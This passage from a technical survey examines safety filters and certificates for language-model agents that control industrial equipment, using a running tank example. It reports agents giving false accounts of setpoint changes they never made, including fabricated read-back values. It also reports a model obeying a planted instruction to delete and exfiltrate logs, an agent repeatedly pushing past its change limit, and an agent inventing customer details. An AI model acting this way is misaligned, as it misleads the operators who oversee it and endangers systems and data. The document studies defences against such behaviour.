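The quality of the simulator limits the whole design. It can check a remedy only for faults that somebody has modelled. The agent may also try several plans, which raises the chance that a dangerous one passes. If the simulator wrongly passed 5 per cent of dangerous plans, an agent that proposed five of them would get at least one through about 23 per cent of the time. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of check before changing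 real machinery and adds the useful requirement that a change must not make the control worse, even if it stays within every limit.

### An agent on a working air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change setpoints on real equipment without human approval. The equipment is a plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies a test chamber with the very dry air some factories need. The plant consists of commercial machines under conventional control, and several research groups use it every day.

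Every command goes through one safety layer, whose code never changes between runs. The layer checks in order whether:

- the setpoint is on the list for this run;
- the value is within its permitted range;
- a person has changed anything on the plant recently;
- the change respects limits on its size, on the total change per hour and per run, and on the waiting time since the last one.

If the command passes, the layer writes the value, reads it back and logs it. It logs refusals too.

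Joo and Kim made 14 live runs, most with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and some with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In eight runs the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a band between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. The agent could change only one setpoint in each run. It knew the goal but had to discover from refusals which setpoint it could change and by how much.

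The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. In all eight dew-point runs, they reached it 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. In four of the six temperature runs, they reached it in about an hour. The other two began with the chamber unusually warm after other researchers' experiments, so it is unclear whether any agent could have succeeded.

The log of refusals is more informative about safety. The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for setpoints that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. No setpoint changed except through the layer. Much of the 41 per cent refusal rate arose because the agents were not told the limits, and a tool that reported them would probably have lowered it. But one agent kept requesting more change after it had reached the limit on total change, until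 five refusals in a row ended the run.

Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint. The plant's guidance recommends adjusting this together with the air temperature, so the agents were following good advice. Limits on single setpoints can evidently block sensible combinations of changes, and operators who want to allow these combinations need a tool that makes both changes as one checked operation.

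The agents' reports of their own work were much less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, they described setpoint changes that they had never made. One agent sent no command for more than three hours, yet reported five changes and gave supposed read-back values for four of them. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. These false reports did not affect the limits, because the layer acts only on commands, but they would have badly misled an operator who relied on them. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log has to be the official record.

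Joo and Kim did not compare the agents in the live runs with an operator or a conventional program, and the stakes were low, since a half-degree deviation in a test chamber would not injure anyone. They did compare different ways to supply knowledge to four open-weight models, using nine tasks replayed from the plant's records. Given only the names and units of the signals, the models avoided each task's most tempting mistake 60.5 per cent of the time. Adding a prepared description of the plant to the prompt raised this to 80.2 per cent. A search tool for the operating journal did little to improve diagnosis, mainly because the models used it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. An agent's procedures and past incidents may therefore need to be in its prompt, at least in summary, rather than available only through a search tool.

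### A learned filter in simulated driving

The fallbacks described so far are conventional software that has to be written. For equipment where no one has written a fallback, engineers can train the filter instead, or build one from operating logs. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, first published in October 2025, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a filter for a simulated car. The car's driver is a language model that receives descriptions of obstacles in words and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight.

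The ReGuard filter is itself a small language model with one billion parameters. For each steering command, its monitor estimates how close the car would come to an obstacle if the filter's own driving policy took over right after it. If the monitor predicts a collision, that policy steers instead. ReGuard learned monitoring and steering together from simulated drives and their outcomes.

When ReGuard did all the driving, the car safely reached its goal in 77.3 per cent of drives and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version given the exact positions of the car and obstacles reached the goal in 85.2 per cent, so using verbal descriptions reduced accuracy somewhat. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and without further training, reached it in 39.5 per cent. As a filter around three other language models, ReGuard gave the highest success rate of the methods tested.

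One baseline filter only detected danger and then ended the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate only for that reason, since a real car would still be moving towards the obstacle. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely helped, because the detector looked only one step ahead and raised the alarm too late for the car to steer clear. A monitor has to allow for what its fallback can do, just as the tank's switching rule has to allow for the valve's closing time.

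ReGuard nevertheless lacks the verified fallback that made Simplex convincing. Its monitor also overestimates the fallback, flagging only 56 per cent of the commands from which ReGuard could not recover. Nearly a fifth of drives with ReGuard still ended in a crash, so it could improve an agent's performance when placed in front of a conventional safety system, but it could not replace that system.

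### Dangers outside the limits

Limits protect only against hazards that somebody thought of. The tank's filter checks only for a high level, so it would let the agent run the tank dry and ruin a pump that draws from it. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a machine for coating mirrors. The machine's interlocks apply to both the agent and human operators, since both send commands through the same path. But the safety layer has no model of the coating process. Limits on thickness, running time and how fast the power may rise are project rules that the machine does not enforce, so an agent could ruin a mirror without triggering an interlock.

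Commands that are each permitted can also be dangerous together. For example, two tanks may drain into a third that has room for the contents of only one. If the filter on each drain valve checks only its own tank, both filters can approve and the third tank overflows. The same can happen over time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that filters for vehicles mostly check local matters, such as whether a manoeuvre would cause a collision, and can approve a turn that leaves the vehicle too little range to finish its route. Checking each command against the state of the whole plant and what has to happen next addresses both problems. Joo and Kim's limit on total change is a simple form of this check that covers many small steps in one direction. A complete check needs a model of the whole plant, which makes the filter more complex and harder to verify.

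A second copy of the filter offers little extra protection because it has the same software faults as the first. *GURU* cites experience from digital control systems in nuclear plants, where such shared faults are the main worry. The usual defence is to build the backup differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components. For the tank, a float switch that cuts power to the inlet valve is a better backup than a second program that runs the same calculation.

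### When the level reading is wrong

Every filter described here starts from a measurement, which can be wrong. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England and caused an explosion, with no AI involved. The tank had a gauge for the staff and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling automatically, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's official report, *Buncefield*. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) reports that the gauge had stuck, as it had repeatedly since August, and that the switch did not work. The damage exceeded $1.6 billion.

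A barrier filter connected to that gauge would not have prevented the accident. The gauge showed the same level from about 3 am while petrol kept flowing in at 550 cubic metres an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). The filter would have calculated the same safe margin every second. According to a chart of the accident's causes from the EU's Joint Research Centre, the depot's level alarms were effectively disabled too, because they used the gauge's signal. Staff knew that the gauge tended to stick and timed the filling with alarm clocks.

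The right remedy is to compare the gauge with something else, and the alarm clocks were a crude way of doing this. The tank should have been full by 5.20 am, so about 1,300 cubic metres went in while the reading did not change. A program that compared the gauge reading with the inflow could have detected the mismatch within minutes. In the terms of Wan and colleagues' proof, the flow measurement distinguishes two states that look identical on the gauge.

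The same check is easy to add to our tank. A valve that is 60 per cent open for 30 seconds should raise the level by 9 points if nothing flows out. If the reading hardly moves, the filter should stop the agent. It should not hand the valve to the usual fallback, the tank's controller, because the controller reads the same gauge and would keep filling the tank. The safe response to a sensor fault is to shut the inlet.

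### Every excursion is a demand on the trip

Each time the agent lets the tank reach 88 per cent, it places a demand on the trip, so a plant that never has an accident may still be reducing its safety margin. For functions that face less than one demand a year, Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* gives the formula used earlier, the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand.

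The trip has a failure probability of 0.005 and faces one demand every five years, so it only just meets the owner's target and leaves no margin for an agent. Suppose the owner first improves the ordinary controller and halves the demands to one every ten years.

| Demands per year | Overflows per year | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, without an agent | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
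| 0.2, the most the owner can accept | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 0.8, with an agent that often goes too far | 0.004 | 250 years |

An agent that adds 0.7 demands a year makes overflows eight times as frequent, even though the trip still stops 995 of every 1,000 excursions. The plant would probably run for decades without an overflow, and its staff might take this as proof that the limits work. To get back to one overflow in 2,000 years, the owner would need a trip that fails on at most 0.000625 of demands, which means moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

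The owner can therefore allow the agent to cause one demand every ten years. Whether a filter can hold the agent to that rate depends on the filter's reliability. For ordinary control software, the lowest failure rate that HSE allows anyone to claim is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.088 a year. In the worst case, the agent pushes against the limit so often that every filter failure leads to a demand. The total from all causes is then about 0.19 demands a year, or one overflow in roughly 1,070 years, which is just within the target.

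This result leaves almost no margin. It holds only if the filter stops the level below 88 per cent, unlike the one that measured headroom from 90, and if the filter and the trip fail independently. If they share a level gauge, multiplying the two figures badly understates the risk.

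## The case for certifying the tool interface instead of the model

AI companies replace their language models every few months, but the tank's write tool could keep the same parameters and checks for years. If engineers can certify that the tool keeps the tank safe whatever a model requests, they only have to do it once. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) says that such a certificate "belongs to the interface, not the model".

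A certificate here means a mathematical bound on the chance of harm, together with the evidence for it, not an approval from a certification body. Wan and colleagues' proof gives conditions under which a plant can change models, but it takes the filter's rules and error rates as given. An owner still has to choose the rules and estimate the risk that remains once they are in force.

### From losses to rules

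Many hazard analyses start from a component that breaks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use widely in aviation and for self-driving vehicles, starts from the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it, even if every component works. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt it to agents:

1. List the people the agent affects, including those who never use it.
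2. List what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss.
3. Find the behaviour that could lead to each loss.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn each requirement into a rule that software can check without asking the model.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books a medical appointment that overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague, and the email reveals what the appointment is for. All the tools worked correctly, but combining them caused harm. The analysis produces a rule on data flow and a rule on the sequence of calls. The first is that no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient. The second is that an email to every attendee must directly follow each change.

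In the tank example, one command opens the inlet valve to 60 per cent for 30 seconds. The people affected include the operators and those who rely on the pump that draws from the tank. An overflow could harm their health, and a dry tank could ruin the pump and cut off their supply. Listing the second loss improves on the filter in the previous section, which checked only for a high level. STPA then considers four ways a command can be unsafe.

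| Type of unsafe command | Example on the inlet valve | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent never sends a command to close the valve | The valve closes by itself when the duration ends |
| Sent in the wrong conditions | The valve opens to 60 per cent with the tank at 78 | The tool refuses if the predicted level is above 85 |
| Sent at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The valve opens before anyone has put the trip back in service | The tool checks the trip before each opening |
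| Lasts too long or ends too soon | Filling stops while the pump still needs liquid | The tool warns the operator when the level is low |

Most of these requirements are already in the write tool's contract, but the analysis gives a reason for each and shows where a requirement is missing. The filter and the operator also issue commands, so the same four types apply to them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies this approach to software that uses a language model for hazard analysis. It finds hazards such as an unlogged call to the model and a report released with unresolved errors. On the tank, this step would uncover a filter that won't close the valve.

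Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers.

| Tier | What the software does | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the call | An opening based on a level quoted in a maintenance log |
| Mustlist | Requires a further call | A reading of the valve's position after every opening |
| Allowlist | Runs the call without asking | Closing the valve |
| Confirmation | Asks a person | The first opening after maintenance |

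The blocklist rule works only if the software can trace where a value came from. MCP's tool descriptions include few such details, all optional. Doshi and colleagues would require every server to label what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. But once a model has read a maintenance log, the log may influence everything the model writes afterwards, so a strict rule would block every later opening. The tank's write tool avoids this problem by taking its own reading of the level and ignoring the agent's.

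Doshi and colleagues checked their rules by modelling the calendar tools in Alloy, a language for logical specifications, and using its analyser to search every sequence of calls up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent move meetings and notify people. Doshi and colleagues checked only a model of the tools and were still planning software to enforce the rules on real calls. They also say that safety-critical settings may call for very limited autonomy, or for no agent at all.

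### Rules that a filter cannot enforce

A filter checks each call just before it takes effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies the rules such a filter can enforce without ever interfering with a compliant agent. Any breach of such a rule must happen at a definite point in the run, and the filter must be able to detect that point from the calls so far. A daily cap on how much the agent adds to the tank meets this condition, because a specific call takes the total over the cap.

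A filter cannot enforce the rule "every opening is eventually followed by a closing." However long the valve has been open, the closing command might still come, so the filter can never detect a violation. Ray's example is a payment that needs a later confirmation. Software that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but a filter must allow or block the payment before then.

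Some mustlist rules run into this difficulty. If an email must *directly* follow each calendar change, the filter can block every other action until the agent sends the email, but it cannot make the agent send it. An agent that stops then leaves the attendees uninformed, and on the tank it would leave the valve open. The write tool should therefore close the valve itself when the duration ends, whether or not it receives another command.

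The limits are tighter if the agent can run programs of its own. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and, once it finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. An algorithm exists if memory and running time are limited, but the problem is still intractable in general.

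This still allows a filter to compare a predicted level with 85 per cent, but it means engineers should certify a fixed list of calls with bounded parameters rather than a tool that accepts any script. At the Advanced Light Source, where Osprey's agent generates scripts, a certificate could cover each write that a script makes to the control system, but not scripts in general.

### From logs to a certificate

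Baheri and Wei use the records that agents already produce to calculate an upper limit on the chance of harm during a task of at most T tool calls.

A model's choice can depend on its whole transcript, which is everything it has read and written. Engineers replace the transcript with a short list of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false. For the tank, four predicates could be that the level is below 55 per cent, from 55 to 66, from 66 to 77, or from 77 to 88. A fifth could be that the level has reached 88, which triggers the trip and counts as harm. The agent can hold the valve at one of five openings from 0 to 60 per cent for 30 seconds, or call HALT, which ends the task and hands over to a person. The four level bands and five openings make 20 state-action pairs.

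Engineers estimate what each call does by counting, for each pair, how often the logged level stayed in its band and how often it moved up. The logged agent chose its calls in response to earlier results, so the number of visits to a pair depends on what happened there. Engineers therefore decide how many visits to use before looking at the data, take the first visits up to that number and discard the rest. If a pair has too few visits, they allow any probabilities for the outcomes on its list.

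**Put a margin around each estimate.** The margin, or radius, is

β = √[(2 / n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ)]

Here n is the number of visits used, k the number of possible outcomes, R the number of pairs with more than one outcome, and δ the accepted chance that at least one estimate is off by more than its radius. The radius limits the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true probabilities. Since probability added to one outcome must come from others, the probability shifted from safe outcomes to harmful ones is at most half the radius.

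**Work backwards from the end of the task.** Let V₀ be 1 in a state where harm has happened and 0 elsewhere. With j calls left, the worst-case risk in state s is

Vⱼ(s) = max over permitted calls a, and over probabilities q within the radius, of Σ q(s′) × Vⱼ₋₁(s′)

At each step, the calculation uses the most harmful permitted call and the most harmful probabilities consistent with the logs. After T steps, it gives the limit for the whole task.

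If the calculated risk from the starting state exceeds the owner's budget, the program forbids one call in one state and recalculates, repeating until the risk is within budget. It forbids rarely used calls first. HALT is never forbidden, so the program always ends with a certified filter, though in the worst case that filter permits only HALT.

The theorem shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, no model behind the filter, even an adversarial one, has a higher chance of causing harm than the calculated limit. This result depends on the list of possible outcomes being complete and on several assumptions about the equipment.

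### Experiments on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with a forbidden block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. From 12,000 logged episodes, the program built a filter with a certified risk limit of 0.072, and the true worst-case risk was 0.009. They repeated this with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified limit every time. The method's caution also made the filter restrictive, forbidding about half of all state-action pairs. The filter would have forbidden a quarter if the method could have used every logged visit.

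The second test used a simulated file system in which an agent must get confirmation before changing a production file. The logs came from a competent scripted agent that never took the harmful routes. A filter that treated the estimates from these logs as exact gave those routes a probability of zero and forbade nothing, and an adversary then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treated the routes as unknown and blocked them by forbidding only 4.2 per cent of pairs.

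They put seven controllers behind this filter: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two settings each. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the controllers' rates of harm ranged from 0 to 84.7 per cent of episodes. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 episodes, although that many clean runs alone would only put an upper bound of 0.29 per cent on their average rate of harm.

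Without a filter, the largest model obeyed the planted instruction in 31 of 39 attacks. The filter blocked the deletion each time, and the model finished as many tasks as it did without the filter. These results show that the same filter can contain quite different models. They are less informative about hazards that engineers overlook, because the same people chose the predicates and designed the harmful routes.

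### How much data the tank would need

Suppose that each of the tank's 20 pairs has two possible outcomes, that the owner wants 95 per cent confidence and that the logs contain 10,000 visits to each pair. The radius is then

β = √[(2 / 10,000) × ln(2 × 20 / 0.05)] ≈ 0.037

About 0.018 of probability can therefore shift towards harm at each step. In the top band, where reaching 88 per cent is possible, each opening carries an assumed 1.8 per cent chance of harm, even if the logs record none. Over ten openings in a row, the upper limit on the chance of harm is about 17 per cent.

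The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so reducing the shift to 0.0001 takes about 330 million visits to each pair. At one command every 30 seconds, 10,000 visits take three and a half days and 330 million take nearly 320 years. Even then, an agent sending commands from the top band all year could cause up to 105 demands on the trip, and the owner can accept only one in ten years.

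Some of this data requirement comes from the formula, which is no tighter for rare outcomes than for common ones. For an outcome that never appears in the logs, an exact bound would reach 0.0001 with about 60,000 visits.

Engineers can reduce the data they need much further by shortening the list of possible outcomes. Opening the valve to 60 per cent for 30 seconds adds at most 10.2 points, including the time it takes to close, so a tank below 77 per cent cannot reach 88 in one command. The method then needs no logs to rule out that outcome. The tank's certificate would depend mostly on this calculation and on forbidding openings in the top band, and only slightly on the logs.

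### When stopping is not safe

The theorem assumes that HALT leads to safety from every state in which harm has not yet happened. This is usually true in a file system. On the tank, HALT would have to shut the inlet, which takes up to four seconds. If the tank is at 87 per cent and the inlet is fully open, the level will reach 89 before the valve closes. Engineers can satisfy the assumption by counting such states as harmful, so that the filter keeps the agent out of them. For an aircraft, or a reactor that needs cooling, HALT has to start a separately verified fallback, which Baheri and Wei do not supply.

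Refusals cause a similar problem. In the experiment with language models, the filter blocked a forbidden call and asked again, and halted the task only at the fourth refusal in a row. The theory assumes that a blocked call takes no time. But if an agent takes ten seconds over each proposal, four proposals take 40 seconds, during which an open inlet raises the level by 20 points. Ray's theory also assumes that a block has no effect on the outside world, and explicitly leaves out delays and retries. The tank's filter could halt at the first refusal, or engineers could count each refusal as a call with its own outcomes and logs.

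The certificate also doesn't help if equipment is in trouble before the agent starts, because its limit is then already 1. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this case on a simulated power grid with overloaded lines that took several commands to fix. It tested the same language model with different command filters, running 21 episodes with each. A filter that accepted only commands restoring the whole grid at once recovered the grid in none of its episodes, because it refused every first step.

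Their own filter tries each command on a copy of the simulator. It accepts a command if it causes no new overloads and doesn't make any existing overload noticeably worse. The agent recovered the grid in all 21 episodes with this filter, and in only one without a filter. Checking only the total overload led to at most nine recoveries. A command that changes two overloads from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1 reduces the total while nearly doubling one of them.

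Each check took at most 30 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle. However, the simulator matched the "live" grid exactly, which no real plant's simulator does. The filter also lets an overload grow by 5 per cent at each step, which could compound to 48 per cent over an episode's eight steps.

### When the plant or the predicates change the odds

Another assumption is that a call has the same chance of each outcome whenever the agent makes it. Suppose the owner installs the larger pump from an earlier example, which fills the tank at 0.8 points a second. A 60 per cent opening now adds 16 points instead of 10, so a tank at 76 per cent can pass 88 in one command. The old list of outcomes did not include this outcome, and an incomplete list invalidates the whole certificate. Baheri and Wei say that the certificate survives a change of model only if the environment, tools, permissions, predicates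 and definition of harm stay the same. A new pump therefore requires a new analysis and new logs, just as a new model would if engineers had certified the model.

The predicates must also capture everything in the past that affects what happens next. The tank's level bands do not meet this requirement. If the level has just entered the 55–66 band, one opening to 60 per cent usually leaves it there, but a second always moves it up. The chance of moving up therefore depends on earlier calls that the predicates do not record.

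Baheri and Wei account for such gaps with a tolerance η, which engineers declare and add to every radius. It is the most that the outcome probabilities can differ between two histories with the same predicates. This raises the limit for a task of T calls by at most T × η / 2, so a tolerance of 0.01 adds at most 0.05 over ten calls. For the tank's bands, however, η is at its maximum of 2, because the same opening always moves the level up after one history and never does after another. The added term is then 1 for each call, which makes the limit uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

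The calculation is still useful at this extreme. When every probability is allowed, it assumes the worst listed outcome each time, so the logs no longer matter. The resulting filter forbids any opening when the level is above 77 per cent, a limit an engineer could work out from the flow rate. The write tool's own rule is better because it uses the measured level and can still allow a small opening at 80 per cent.

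A statistical test can reveal missing predicates by checking whether the outcome of a call still depends on the previous state once the current one is known. When Baheri and Wei deleted the predicate that records confirmation in the file system, the test flagged four of the seven pairs it could examine. It found nothing wrong with the full set, but they stress that it can only refute a set of predicates, not certify one.

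Leaving out history can also make a filter too strict. Zhong and Zhu (2026) prove in *AI Harness* that a simplified description can cover every request an agent might make and still leave the filter with no response it can certify. This happens when the description merges situations that need different responses. For example, a filter that sees only the level has to respond the same way whether the record shows that a drain is open for maintenance or closed.

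Finally, the method learns from logs of normal operation, which is a problem for physical equipment but mostly not for a file system. The filter treats any call that never appears in the logs as completely uncertain, and forbids it if it might lead to harm. Normal logs lack emergency actions, such as dumping liquid into a spare tank, so the filter may block these actions in an emergency unless engineers analyse them separately and exempt them.

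### What filters cost in finished tasks

A filter that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero but completes no tasks. Zhong and Zhu treat staying safe and completing the task as separate guarantees because an agent can stay safe by stalling. Baheri and Wei's certificate covers only safety, so an owner has to measure separately how much useful work the filter prevents.

Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Verifier Tax*, using simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In one set-up, the model's calls ran directly. In another, the same model also planned each step and checked every call against the written rules before it ran. If a call was refused, the agent could revise it. They ran 2,970 episodes, including some with a checker that did not have the rules.

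| Model and task | Finished: direct / checked | Finished with no rule broken: direct / checked | Tokens used when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

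Checking hardly changed how many tasks the agents finished, but it more than doubled the computation in most cases and produced very few safe completions. Agents rarely recovered from a refusal. In one episode without the checker, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the system accepted the lookup. Sah and colleagues recommend that ordinary software confirm that every identifier came from an earlier tool result.

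The study is a poor guide to the overhead of a conventional filter. Its checker was a small language model, and after three refusals the system ran the last proposal anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of checked episodes. The extra time could still be a problem for moving equipment. Checked agents called the model 1.6 to 2.2 times as often. If a ten-second decision grew in proportion, it would take 16 to 22 seconds, and an open inlet would add 3 to 6 more points to the tank than it would in ten seconds.

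Ray found a clearer loss of useful work by running an agent 949 times with and without a filter that relied on a small language model's judgement. The filter cut successful attacks from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent, but it also stopped 78 per cent of all calls and cut finished tasks from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A lighter filter stopped 12 per cent of calls and barely reduced finished tasks, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

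Filters with fixed rules have done better. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks on a call's parameters and on the database can help agents finish more tasks by preventing errors they could not recover from. In Baheri and Wei's file system, one of the Qwen models finished 3.3 per cent of its tasks without the filter and 38.7 per cent with it. The model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation, and when the filter blocked the change, it went back and obtained confirmation. At one setting, the smallest model always began with the forbidden call. With the filter, it always halted safely but never finished a task.

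A filter also changes what an agent does next. When Ray repeated 389 tasks with and without the stricter filter, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. The owner cannot predict such cases from an unfiltered agent's logs, and another model may respond differently to the same refusals. So even where a certificate remains valid after a change of model, the owner has to test whether the new model can still do its work behind the filter.

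## Whether an agent can keep up with a process that changes while it reasons

A filter can refuse a command that arrives too late, but it cannot make the agent faster. If an agent reads our tank at 72 per cent and takes 30 seconds to act, the tank is 87 per cent full by the time it acts. Engineers therefore need to know how much time the process allows and which of the agent's steps use it up.

### The delay between reading and acting

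The delay that matters runs from an observation to the moment the resulting action takes effect, so it is longer than the model's response time. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this delay as "action age" in *The World Won't Wait*. In one of their games of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667, so it had already moved when the response arrived and the turn led it into an obstacle.

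For the tank, suppose the agent reads the level and then makes three model calls: one to check the live limits, one to simulate a command and one to send it. The model's time below is close to a measured average, but the network and approval times are guesses.

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Age of the level reading | up to 2 |
| Network, in both directions | 1 |
| Model, three calls of 4 seconds | 12 |
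| Write tool's checks | 0.1 |
| Operator's approval, if required | 15 |
| Valve movement | 4 |
| Total without approval / with approval | 19.1 / 34.1 |

With the inlet fully open, the tank level rises by nearly 10 points during the shorter delay and by 17 during the longer one. Faster networks or checks would hardly change this, because the model and the operator account for most of the delay.

The model's time per decision comes from *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 current models on 50 tasks that continued while the model reasoned, such as bidding in an auction or steering through traffic. For some of these models, the table shows the average time per decision, how far our tank would rise during three such decisions, and the share of tasks completed.

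| Model and reasoning effort | Seconds per decision | Rise in the tank over three decisions (points) | Tasks completed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 4.0 | 6.0 | 42.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 6.5 | 9.8 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 5.2 | 7.8 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3, high | 7.2 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 2.7 | 4.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT Realtime 2, low | 1.6 | 2.4 | 15.3 |
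| OpenAI Decisions | 1.1 | 1.7 | 9.3 |

These averages are too low for a safety calculation. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 3.4 seconds, but it once spent 12.5 seconds on the opening move of a board game that allowed ten, because it kept rechecking coordinates. Pan and colleagues measured an average of 19 seconds for GPT-6.1-sol in their own games. The application should therefore set a time limit on each decision and call the hold tool when time runs out, so that the owner can plan for a known maximum delay.

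Control periods vary far more than these response times do. On a power grid, a protective relay typically has tens of milliseconds to react to a short circuit. Automatic controllers adjust generators every few seconds to balance supply and demand, and many operators reschedule generation every five minutes. A four-second decision is about a hundred times too slow for the relay, takes a whole cycle of the balancing controller, and takes just over 1 per cent of the five-minute scheduling interval.

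### How much margin a slow agent needs

Let x be the level that the agent reads, r the fastest rate at which the level can rise, D the total delay and L the limit. By the time the command takes effect, the level may have reached x + r × D. Keeping this at or below L requires

L − x ≥ r × D

The margin below the limit must be at least the rate of change times the delay. With a limit of 90 per cent, a rate of 0.5 points a second and a delay of 30 seconds, the margin is 15 points, so the agent has to base its decision on a reading of 75 per cent or lower.

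In practice the agent needs more than that. If the 30 seconds do not include the valve's four seconds, the delay is 34 seconds. The agent should also stay below the trip point of 88, which lowers the last usable reading to 71. At the reading of 72 in the opening example, it is therefore too late to avoid a trip.

An agent that finishes one decision before taking the next reading needs still more margin. Suppose it reads 60 per cent, spends 30 seconds concluding that the valve can stay open, and then reads 75. It needs another 30 seconds to decide to close the valve, so its command comes too late. Because the level rises 15 points during each decision, the agent has to decide to close the valve at any reading above 56 per cent. It can therefore run this tank safely only by leaving much of it empty, whereas an agent that decides in four seconds can leave the valve open at readings up to 82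 per cent.

The formula has to use the fastest rate the equipment can produce, not the current rate. With the larger pump from an earlier example, a 30-second delay needs a margin of 24 points. If the rate can grow during the delay, as in a chemical reaction that heats itself, engineers have to use the highest rate it could reach before the command takes effect.

### When a loop with a slow agent stays stable

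Margins keep the tank from overflowing, but a delayed agent can also make the level swing up and down. Suppose the agent can fill and drain the tank, has a target level of 70 per cent and reads 60. It orders a flow that will add 10 points over 30 seconds. Because it takes 30 seconds to decide, its next reading is still 60, and it orders the same correction again. The level climbs to 80, the agent makes the same mistake on the way down, and the level keeps swinging between 60 and 80. If the agent corrected only half the error each time, the swings would die out. Telling it which of its commands have yet to take effect would also help.

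*Large Language Models in the Loop*, the survey of language models in control systems, treats such delays as a problem control engineers have long handled in networks that deliver messages late or lose them. A model's reasoning time is treated as a network delay and a failed call as a lost message, after which the equipment keeps using the last value it received. Calls to the model come at irregular intervals, like readings from a sensor that reports only occasionally. A wrong answer, which the equipment will act on, counts as a disturbance.

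In the survey's design, the agent chooses a setting θ, such as a setpoint, and a fast controller uses it until the next one arrives. The setting is the ideal value θ* plus an error δ:

θ = θ* + δ, where P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε)

The second part means that the probability of an error larger than ε is at most β(ε). In addition, an error in the setting must change the controller's output only in proportion to the error's size. The controller, given ideal settings, must also be "input-to-state stable", which means that a limited disturbance pushes the equipment only a limited distance from its intended state. The equipment then stays within a band around that state, and the band widens as the agent's errors grow and as the time between its calls lengthens. The survey calls this "a design template, not a theorem", because engineers have to prove the conditions for each system.

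The tank shows why the second condition matters. If the agent chooses a setpoint of 75 when 70 would be ideal, the controller holds the level at 75, even if the agent's next call is an hour away. If the agent instead sets the valve directly, and chooses a 45 per cent opening when 40 per cent would match what the pump removes, the level rises by 1.5 points a minute for as long as the valve stays there. Limiting the size of the valve error does not fix this design, because even a small error moves the level further from its target until the agent corrects it.

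The weakest part of the template is β, because a value measured for one model and task may not apply to another. Engineers can avoid relying on it by having the write tool reject any setpoint outside 60 to 75 per cent, which limits the error to a fixed maximum for every model. Even so, the survey finds almost no work on networked control that proves stability with a language model included, and very little analysis of what happens when a model switches equipment between operating modes.

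The same theory includes event-triggered control, in which software monitors the state and calls the agent when the state has changed by a set amount since the last call. For the tank, the software could call the agent after a change of 3 points, which saves calls while the level is steady. The level at which it calls the agent must still leave the full margin for the agent's delay.

### Tests in which the clock keeps running

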